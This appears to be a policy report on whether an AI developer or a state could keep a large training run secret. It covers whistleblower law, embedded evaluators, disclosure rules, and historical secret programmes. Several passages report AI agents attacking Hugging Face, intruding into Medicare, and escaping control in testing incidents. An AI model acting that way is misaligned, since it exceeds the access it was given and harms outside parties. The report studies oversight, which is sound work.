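AI developers commonly require employees to sign confidentiality agreements that last beyond their employment. Trade-secret law reinforces these agreements. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it and it is valuable because others don't know it. The size of a training run and the methods behind it would probably qualify, so the developer could sue an employee who passed them to a rival.

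The risk of losing equity may deter employees from talking more than the threat of a lawsuit does, because their shares can be worth many years of salary. In May 2024 journalists reported that OpenAI's exit papers let it cancel the vested equity of departing employees who didn't sign a promise not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left the month before, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and it dropped the terms.

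A company can also fire people who talk to outsiders. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* reports his claim that OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders replied that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and were not fired for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information was involved. Either way, the remaining staff now know that contact with an outside evaluator can end in dismissal. But firing people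 also removes much of the company's hold over them, and all three were criticising OpenAI in public within about a week.

Staff can also choose to leave. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. People who move aren't allowed to disclose trade secrets, but a rival that hires several members of a team may still infer a lot from what they choose to work on. Others leave in protest. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and said publicly that he didn't want to be part of a race to build self-improving AI, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

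This kind of unease is fairly common. Jasmine Wang, another of the dismissed researchers, was one of 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes her guess that the signatories make up 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. At 9%, about six of the 65 people who knew the full scale of the reference run would be signatories. Signing a petition is a much smaller step than exposing a project, and a developer would try to keep known dissenters off the team, though it couldn't identify all of them.

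### What a contract can't forbid

A confidentiality agreement can't lawfully prevent every report to the authorities. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, also forbids companies from hindering reports to it. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* confirms that employees may report concerns to the SEC, two federal labour agencies and California's attorney general, and describes a line for anonymous internal reports. AIWI, which evaluates AI companies' whistleblowing policies, called it the most comprehensive public commitment from any frontier developer. At the time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies.

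California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, adds protection for employees who report a serious danger to public safety or a violation of the Act. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Of the 200 staff in the middle estimate, that would include many of the 25 evaluators but probably few of the 80 people in pre-training and infrastructure, who know more about the run's size. Broader state law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities.

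Both kinds of protection depend on what the employee reports. No US law requires a developer to announce a training run, so hiding one from the public isn't in itself a violation. An engineer who told a journalist about a hidden run could lose her job and face a lawsuit. If a law or treaty required developers to declare large runs, she could report an undeclared one to the authorities as a violation, and California law would protect her. A duty to declare would therefore make staff who knew about an undeclared run much more dangerous to the operator, even without inspections.

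### Outsiders with a right to look

The table lists the main groups outside the technical team who can demand information from a developer. The numbers are rough judgements of how many people would handle that information, except for the figure for embedded evaluators (outside researchers who work inside the company), which comes from actual teams.

| Group | People | What they see | Would they notice the reference run? | What they can do |
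|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | About 10 | Budgets, major decisions, managers' reports | Probably, if managers are honest | Stop it |
| Large investors | 5–10 | Accounts and forecasts | Unlikely | Withhold future money |
| Financial auditors | 10–30 | Spending, contracts, assets | Unlikely if the company owns the chips | Refuse to approve the accounts |
| Insurers | 2–5 | Answers to their questions | Very unlikely | Refuse or cancel cover |
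| Embedded evaluators | 6–12 | Agreed models, records and staff | Depends on their access | Report it |
| Safety auditors | 5–10 | Compliance with safety rules | Possibly, but perhaps only afterwards | Report it |
| Regulators | 5–20 | Filings and answers to legal demands | Not from most filings | Investigate, fine or sue |

This adds about 40 to 100 people to the 200 staff, but few of them would recognise the run. Only the board could reliably stop it once it had started.

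Directors depend on managers for most of what they know about a company. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI now has a stronger formal role. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that the nonprofit kept total control only over safety and security decisions after OpenAI's restructuring, and that state attorneys general secured commitments on those decisions. This gives the directors power over a dangerous run, but they can use it only if someone tells them about the run.

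Financial auditors see a company's spending, but they look for errors large enough to mislead investors. For a company without steady profits, they often set that threshold at 0.5–1% of revenue. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, the threshold would be $250–500 million. Renting chips for the reference run would cost $410–475 million, which is within that range. Even if the cost exceeded the threshold, the auditors would mainly check whether the company had recorded it correctly. If the developer already owned the chips, there would be no separate bill for the run.

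Investors have a similar view of the company, unless they are also its cloud provider. Insurers know even less. They ask about risks when they sell a policy and can refuse to pay if the customer lied, but a lie would normally come up only after something had gone wrong.

### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss risks that arise earlier, when only the developer is using the model. These tests would also miss any secret model that the developer didn't submit.

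In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". The companies have since implemented these pledges very differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in a few predefined categories but can't veto publication.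 METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, so it could warn the public that something was wrong without revealing the details.

METR would have a good chance of hearing about a run that many of Anthropic's staff knew about, but much less chance if Anthropic hid the run from its own risk assessors too. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have a legal right to see the bank's records, while METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

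OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on a handful of models, starting in early December, and states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the nonprofit's board will receive its full findings. Goodfire, another of the four, will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

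METR's part is the most relevant to a hidden run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan to let METR study the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including saved copies of the model and monitoring records. METR will set its own priorities within that run. But it has to rely on OpenAI's statement that this is the largest run, and the records of one run wouldn't necessarily reveal another.

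An employee would find it hard to tell an assessor discreetly about a different run. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI says no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

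Even good access is of limited use to a small team. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

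Money can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to act as one of its evaluators, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing costs and equipment.

### What disclosure laws would reveal

By December 2026 several governments had passed laws on frontier AI, but most of the reporting duties in these laws begin when a developer releases a model or something goes wrong. The table gives each law's status that month.

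| Rule | Status | Compute threshold | Relevant duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Report critical incidents within 72 hours |
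| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Not compared here | Independent safety audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | None | Admit external auditors or evaluators |

Only the EU rule is likely to produce a notice during the reference run. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The reference project would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so it would pass the threshold on the third day, and notice would be due by day 17 at the latest. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. A developer with no plans to offer the model in Europe could argue that it owed no notice.

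The RAISE Act will apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework, but registration doesn't identify individual training runs. The law covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it might not cover a model that a Californian company trained in Texas and never released.

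Large developers will also have to send New York a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). This is the state requirement most likely to reveal an unreleased model, but it only covers how a company uses a model, so a 90-day training run could finish before the model appeared in any summary. The public may also be unable to see incident reports, which the law exempts from public-records requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

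The fines are small for companies of this size. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is less than 1% of the cost of renting chips for the reference run. A developer might worry more about what investigators would find after it broke the law.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that investigators can learn much more than the public does. The attorney general announced an investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). No court has tested these claims, and the two numbers may be based on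 different definitions of an incident. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

The process took 47 days from subpoena to lawsuit, about half the length of the reference run. But the attorney general already had a reason to investigate, because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. A training run that harmed nobody would give officials no such reason.

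The White House accord adds little legal pressure because nobody can enforce it, but it may still have had some effect. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of meeting its commitments under the accord.

### How quickly company secrets came out

The table compares detection lags in recent AI cases with those for two older corporate secrets. The starting points differ because companies don't always reveal when an incident happened or when they made a decision.

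| Secret | Lag measured from | Detection lag | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Start of the attack, July 2026 | 5 days | The victim disclosed it |
| OpenAI's Medicare intrusion | OpenAI learning of it, August 2026 | 10–40 days | OpenAI told the Australian government |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's decision, date unknown | Unknown | Press report |
| Google's May incident | The incident, May 2026 | 3–5 months | Press report, which Google then confirmed |
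| Google's Dragonfly project | Start of work, spring 2017 | About 15 months | Leak to the press |
| Volkswagen's emissions cheating | First US sales, 2008 | About 7 years | Road tests by outside researchers |

Hugging Face could see the attack on its own systems, so OpenAI could not keep it secret. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own agent was responsible. The intrusion into Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, also affected an outsider, but OpenAI knew about it for 10 to 40 days before telling the Australian government on 10 September, depending on when in August it found out. The delay would be longer if measured from the intrusion itself.

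A training run doesn't normally affect anyone outside the company, so the other cases are closer comparisons. Google confirmed its May incident only in September, after journalists had reported it. A delay that long would have been enough to hide a 90-day run until it was over. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. That was before the planned release, but the model already existed.

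Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China, is the closest match in staff numbers. *The Intercept* reported in August 2018 that knowledge of the project was limited to a few hundred employees, who had kept it out of the press for more than a year. Objections from staff then helped to end it. This single case suggests that a few hundred people can keep a corporate secret for much longer than the reference run would last, even when some of them strongly disapprove. The table can include only secrets that came out, so the true average lag is probably longer.

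### Volkswagen and outside measurement

Volkswagen hid its cheating from regulators who were already testing its cars. Its software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from several diesel cars on ordinary roads, in a project for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

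The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen offered regulators other explanations for more than a year. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after the regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

The official tests failed partly because Volkswagen could predict their conditions. A developer that chooses which models, records and employees an evaluator sees has a similar advantage. The road tests worked because the researchers could get a car without Volkswagen's help, but outsiders cannot test a model that a developer never releases. In the company case, they would also learn little from the building's heat and electricity use.

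US regulators could also pressure Volkswagen because it needed their approval to sell new models. None of the AI laws above requires approval for a training run, so a researcher who found strong but incomplete evidence of a secret run might wait a long time for the developer to confirm it.

### Would developers keep their best models secret?

Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused OpenAI's exit terms, expects secrecy to be the default. In his essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that a frontier ability typically exists for three to nine months before it is publicly announced. If the ability appeared at the end of a 90-day run, the public would hear of it six to twelve months after the run began.

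Kokotajlo predicts that developers will try to extend this gap once they have AI that matches the best human experts, because their leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competition and government intervention. He also expects fewer staff and stricter silos to make secrecy easier. He thinks developers would still tell the White House, but that a president who had already backed the project would be more likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor than to shut it down.

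The gap Kokotajlo describes includes time that developers spend testing models and preparing them for release, so it isn't all deliberate concealment. He also presents it as a guess, without data. The best reply to his prediction is that secrecy is expensive for a company that depends on customers and investors. A model that nobody outside the company can use earns nothing, and a developer that seems to be falling behind may struggle to raise money or hire good researchers. This reply is convincing for today's developers, but it would be weaker in the situation that worries Kokotajlo, where a model is so useful for AI research that its developer prefers to keep it for itself while older models continue to bring in revenue.

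Recent leaks also suggest that a developer would struggle to hide a major model's existence for nine months. The amount of compute used to train it is easier to hide. The press learned that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but apparently not how much compute the model had used. Kokotajlo wants developers to promise to publish their best internal test scores once their models reach certain levels. This would reveal what secret models could do, but not how much compute had gone into them.

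Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to learn about a secret AI project through spying and hacking, even if the American public doesn't. He cites as a precedent the Manhattan Project, which stayed hidden from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

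## How states keep secrets, and where their advantage over companies ends

A government can imprison someone who reveals a secret training run, while a company can only fire or sue them. It can also pay for the run without telling most of its legislature, and order domestic companies to help. These powers remove most of the people and organisations that could block a private operator's run. They have much less effect on foreign suppliers and hardly any on foreign intelligence services. This limit is serious because a state that breaks an AI agreement is mainly hiding from other states.

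### Law, money and land

US officials can classify information that the government owns or controls, and the Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for each unlawful disclosure of defence secrets. Nuclear weapons come under a broader law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, whose "restricted data" the historian Alex Wellerstein describes as a new and sweeping category. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government can even classify nuclear weapons information that private citizens produced on their own, and last did so in 2001. The federation calls this policy constitutionally questionable. AI has no equivalent category. To classify a company's training methods, the US government would probably need a contract with the company or a new law from Congress.

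An engineer who objected to a classified training run and told a journalist about it would risk being imprisoned, as well as fired and sued. She could lawfully complain to an inspector general or the intelligence committees of Congress, but they would have to keep the secret too.

Money is less of an obstacle for a large state. A new site for the reference project would cost about $5 billion, including chips. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost $2 billion in 1945, or about $30 billion in 2012 dollars. It also helped establish the practice of paying for secret programmes from "black" budgets with minimal notice to Congress, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014).

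A government can build on military land, where local permit offices may have no say, and it may be able to generate its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, while the reference project needs about 130. With such a reactor, the project would not depend on a power company that could block it or reveal it, but it would need nuclear engineers.

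Control over the press varies more between countries. The Soviet Union put its nuclear facilities in ten closed cities, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, an article in a CIA journal. American press censorship in the Second World War was voluntary. The Office of Censorship published lists of forbidden topics and rebuked editors who ignored them, but it couldn't fine anyone. In peacetime the US government has even less control. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

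The table applies these powers to the participants in a state project. The entries are judgements.

| Participant | Can it stop the project? | Can it expose the project? |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner and permit office | No | Possibly, through old records or gossip |
| Power company | No | Yes, unless the site generates its own power |
| Domestic builders and equipment makers | Not easily | Yes, through their workers |
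| Investors, auditors and insurers | They have no role | No |
| Legislature | Yes, if it learns of the project and has real power | Yes |
| Skilled staff | Only as a group | Yes |
| Foreign makers of chips and memory | Yes, if the project needs new hardware | Yes, through sales records |
| Foreign makers of power equipment | They can delay it | Yes, through sales records |
| Foreign intelligence services | Only if they prompt sabotage, an attack or political pressure | Yes |

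### Suppliers beyond a government's reach

The Chinese government can give orders to Huawei and SMIC, but not to the American and South Korean companies that make high-bandwidth memory. The United States relies on TSMC in Taiwan for new chips.

The United States also relies on China for parts of its data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which argues that the country should prepare for a government-backed project to build superintelligence, warns that moving this production to the United States would take years. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security. They predict that deliveries of Chinese generators and transformers would slow down "mysteriously" as superintelligence came closer (quoted in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). The Commerce Department drafted a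 rule to restrict Chinese equipment in US data centres, but the Trump administration shelved it in early 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing, according to Lawfare.

Foreign suppliers can only block a project that still needs something from them. A government that had left 100,000 H100e out of its declared stock and kept spare transformers in a warehouse could finish the run even if every foreign company refused to deal with it. But it would have to buy all this in advance, and the sellers' governments might notice the orders.

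### The Manhattan Project

Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) gives a peak of 125,310 employees, taken from an official personnel report. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) gives nearly 129,000. Military personnel may explain some of the difference, since Wellerstein's figure seems to count only contractors' employees.

Many more people than this had a chance to reveal something, because workers kept leaving and being replaced. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, about a fifth of the construction workforce left in an average month. Wellerstein assumes the whole project replaced 17% of its workers each month, which roughly reproduces the 610,000 hires recorded by the end of 1946. On that assumption, about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, nearly four times the peak workforce.

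Turnover would make a similar difference to a secret data centre. Abilene's construction workers averaged 2,500 hours each, which implies that about 1,000 people filled the 900 or so full-time jobs on each building. If 17% of workers had left and been replaced each month, about 3,300 people would have filled those jobs. A state could avoid most of this increase by forbidding workers to leave, but that would give them a grievance.

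Few of the half million people who worked on the Manhattan Project knew what they were building. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, employed a couple of thousand people at most, less than 2% of the peak workforce. Many of them didn't know the final goal either. Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight* quotes Bill Wilcox, who asked at his job interview what he would be working on and was told only that it was secret.

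Keeping Manhattan Project workers ignorant didn't stop them from talking. The project's official history, as cited by the Federation of American Scientists, records more than 1,500 cases of leaks or "loose talk", about one for every 320 people who worked on it. In 1943, investigators heard that Protestant clergymen in the South were preaching about the energy in uranium-235. They traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided that it was harmless. The official history attributes the secrecy mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, not to fear of punishment. A government that trained a model in peacetime, in violation of an agreement its own citizens supported, could expect much less of this goodwill.

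The most serious press leak of the Manhattan Project was a March 1944 article in the *Cleveland Press*, which Wellerstein (2013), *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, reprints. Its author, the columnist John Raper, had been on holiday in New Mexico. He named Los Alamos, put its population at 5,000 to 6,000, identified J. Robert Oppenheimer as its scientific head and mentioned reports of huge explosions. His favourite theory was that the site was developing a beam to stop aircraft engines. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties. The Office of Censorship prevented *Time* from following up the story.

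Germany and Japan seem to have learned nothing from the article. Wellerstein thinks the project was lucky, because an enemy could have combined the information in many such articles. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* reports his view that the army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an open secret in Washington. Even so, it didn't become public knowledge until the United States bombed Hiroshima.

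OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Energy Department history, says the Soviet Union first learned of British and American discussions about an atomic bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the army set up the project. The source was probably John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president, more than three years after the Soviet Union received its first information.

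The project's secrecy also revealed its existence. In April 1942 the physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin because British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A similar silence would be less revealing today, because AI companies already keep many of their methods secret.

Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos. The best known were the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the army machinist David Greenglass. Los Alamos National Laboratory adds a fourth, Oscar Seborer, whose role became public only in 2019. Security staff opened mail and listened to telephone calls, but they caught none of the spies there during the war (Wellerstein 2015, *Why spy?*). Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass didn't know about one another's spying. Compartmentalisation limits what an ordinary worker can reveal, but Fuchs's job in the Theoretical Division required him to know the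 secrets he passed on.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union kept a smaller programme hidden from the West for much longer. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and within two years it had founded Biopreparat, which developed them behind a front of civilian biotechnology. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) estimates that Biopreparat had at least 50,000 staff at 52 sites, with perhaps another 15,000 people in military facilities. Genuine civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site.

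Western governments grasped the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after two senior Biopreparat managers defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Kanatjan Alibekov in 1992. Biopreparat had been running for about 15 years when Pasechnik left. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also credits the defections with revealing the programme's full size.

Western inattention, as well as Soviet secrecy, helped Biopreparat go undetected for so long. Davis argues that after the United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, Western governments lost interest in the threat, closed intelligence desks and cut budgets. Anthrax escaped from a Soviet facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but a senior British official that year still described the biological threat as "nebulous". A state would have a harder time hiding from treaty partners who were looking for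 violations.

Even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to learn about top-level decisions, but they picked up some of the story from military scientists who talked to them at work or while relaxing (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*). Documents from the time were still classified when Zilinskas wrote, so a programme's existence can become public decades before the reasons for it do.

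### Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar

Iran and Syria were hiding single sites, so their cases are closer to hiding an undeclared data centre. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, about two years after work began. Iran argued that its agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, required it to declare the plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

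Iran built its next enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, and a few days later the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services already knew about it. Iran said the project began in 2007, but the IAEA had satellite images of work resuming at the site in 2006.

Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, around 2001, with help from North Korea. US officials said in an April 2008 briefing that satellites had spotted the building, but that a plain outer wall and roof hid its resemblance to a North Korean reactor. Photographs taken inside, which reached Western intelligence services in 2007, confirmed that it was a reactor. Israel bombed it that September, before it began operating. Such disguises can also give a project away, and *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development*,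 a RAND dissertation, looks for signs of deception that analysts could use to find covert programmes.

The table compares the programmes. There seems to be no reliable public headcount for the Iranian and Syrian sites.

| Programme | People | Hidden from | Detection lag | Cause of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 125,000 at peak, 485,000 in total | US public, Germany, Japan | About 3 years | The US used the bomb |
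| Manhattan Project | As above | Soviet Union | None | Spies |
| Biopreparat | At least 50,000, plus 15,000 in military facilities | Western governments | About 15 years | Defectors |
| Natanz | Unknown | IAEA and public | About 2 years | Opposition group |
| Fordow | Unknown | IAEA and public | 2–3 years | Foreign intelligence |
| Al Kibar | Unknown | Israel, US, IAEA | About 6 years | Photographs from inside |

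The number of people involved is a poor predictor of how long a programme stays secret. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, had tens of thousands of staff and stayed secret more than twice as long as Syria's reactor at Al Kibar. However, this comparison leaves out secrets that never came out.

In every case except the Soviet one, exposure came too late to have stopped the reference project. If a state built its data centre as quickly as the first Abilene building was built and then trained for 90 days, it would finish about 19 months after clearing the land. Even Natanz took longer than that to be exposed. Intelligence services may have learned about Natanz and Fordow well before the public did, but they rarely publish the dates.

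### Why a rival can know when the public doesn't

A secret becomes public only if someone is willing and able to publish it. A rival intelligence service needs only one good source to learn a secret, but it may have strong reasons to keep it quiet. The Soviet Union would have gained nothing from telling American newspapers about Los Alamos. The three Western governments waited until 2009 to announce what they knew about Fordow, partly because doing so might have shown Iran how they had found out.

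Rivals can also draw on sources that journalists lack. The OSTI history finds that most Soviet sources in the Manhattan Project spied for ideological reasons and approached Soviet intelligence themselves. It describes penetration as almost unavoidable because so many educated Americans sympathised with communism. An AI project might employ few supporters of a rival government, but some staff could be alarmed enough about the technology to want another government to know about it.

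Intelligence services still make large mistakes. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* concludes that the CIA missed Israel's nuclear site at Dimona and that other countries' agencies did worse. An article in Good Authority, a political science publication, finds that since the 1960s agencies have underestimated nuclear programmes ten times as often as they have overestimated them, and that they were less accurate about larger and more complex programmes. Those estimates were of how far a programme had got, so the finding doesn't mean that large sites are harder to discover.

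How a country organises its intelligence work can matter as much as how well its target keeps secrets. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarises the historian Vince Houghton's argument that American intelligence judged the German bomb programme correctly because Groves controlled the whole effort, and failed against the Soviet programme because nobody had that control after the war. This explanation is hard to separate from others, since the Soviet Union was also much more closed than Germany and the United States had no army there.

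### A company working under state secrecy

Sometimes a state may want a company to do the secret work. The CIA did this in Project Azorian, its attempt to raise a Soviet submarine that had sunk in the Pacific in 1968, at a depth of nearly 5 kilometres. Contractors built a huge recovery ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, and the businessman Howard Hughes provided the cover story, that he was going to mine metals from the seabed. Hughes was famous for secrecy and strange investments, so a mysterious ship surprised few people. In the summer of 1974 the ship lifted part of the submarine while Soviet vessels watched.

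The company was the weak point in the project's secrecy. Burglars had broken into one of Hughes's offices in Los Angeles that June, and officials feared that they had taken a document about the project. More people learned of the project during the search for the document. In February 1975, more than five years after planning began, the *Los Angeles Times* published a partly inaccurate story. The CIA's director persuaded other news organisations to hold back, but they did so for only about six weeks. The first recovery had already taken place by then, but the exposure ended plans for a second.

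An AI developer would give a government better cover than Hughes did, because training large models is its real business. Like Biopreparat, the project would hide among similar civilian work, but the civilian work would be much larger.

Government protection would mostly shut out people who now have some right to examine a developer's work. US securities law lets the government exempt companies from normal accounting requirements for national-security work, so auditors might see less. METR's evaluators would need security clearances and permission to publish. If California's attorney general sued, federal officials could try to keep evidence out of court by claiming it is a state secret. Officials could also discourage the developer's staff from reporting an undeclared run.

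None of this would hide much from a foreign government, which already knows where the leading developers work and who their senior researchers are. If evaluators stopped reporting, or a well-known team stopped releasing models, that government would have a reason to look more closely.

### Securing a US project

Harris and Harris report that US developers are far from being able to keep secrets from China, based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including researchers at leading labs and former intelligence operators. One researcher told them that colleagues jokingly called their company the leading Chinese AI lab. Harris and Harris conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, and that at times it may know more about OpenAI's most advanced work than the US government does.

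These claims deserve some caution because Harris and Harris want the government to act quickly, most of their important sources are anonymous, and they blacked out parts of the report. Their public evidence includes real cases, such as a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets, but it can't show that every lab has been penetrated. They are more convincing on the narrower point that a government taking over a developer would also take over its equipment, its staff and any spies among them. They argue that a secure project would need a new data centre with security built in from the start. Building it would take years and give foreign intelligence agencies another site to detect.

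Vetting the staff would also be slow. AI Frontiers reports that an ordinary US government background check can take months or years. By some measures, it adds, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and the government might be unable to clear many of them. Other researchers might not want the job. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a startup than move to rural North Dakota.

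Excluding foreigners would not stop spying, since three of the four known Los Alamos spies were born in the United States. Stricter controls on access would probably help more. After Edward Snowden leaked secrets from the National Security Agency in 2013, the agency began requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. Sella Nevo, a security researcher at RAND, thinks the strictest rules need apply only to small groups working directly with the most capable models, because most lab work doesn't require access to their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Such rules could protect the model from theft, but everyone else at the lab could still reveal that the project existed.

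### How AI differs from bombs and pathogens

A secret training run would need far fewer people than the nuclear and biological programmes did. With 200 technical staff, 50 operators and 1,000 to 3,300 builders, the reference project would involve less than 1% of the number who worked on the Manhattan Project. A government could choose them more carefully and pay them better. But about 65 of them would see the run's full scale, and a rival might already have a list of likely recruits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the number of people relevant to frontier AI development in the thousands or tens of thousands.

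AI development also leaves fewer kinds of physical evidence. Nuclear work can release detectable radioactive material, and an accident with a pathogen can kill people nearby, as at Sverdlovsk. Scher considers AI research harder to detect than past weapons programmes because chips and data centres are its only inputs that leave much physical trace. He cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the new methods in two well-known models. A state could therefore do much of the research with almost no visible sign of it. The final training run would be far easier to detect because it needs a large data centre. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centres as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. A rival that found one might therefore be able to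 disable it, as Israel did with the Syrian reactor.

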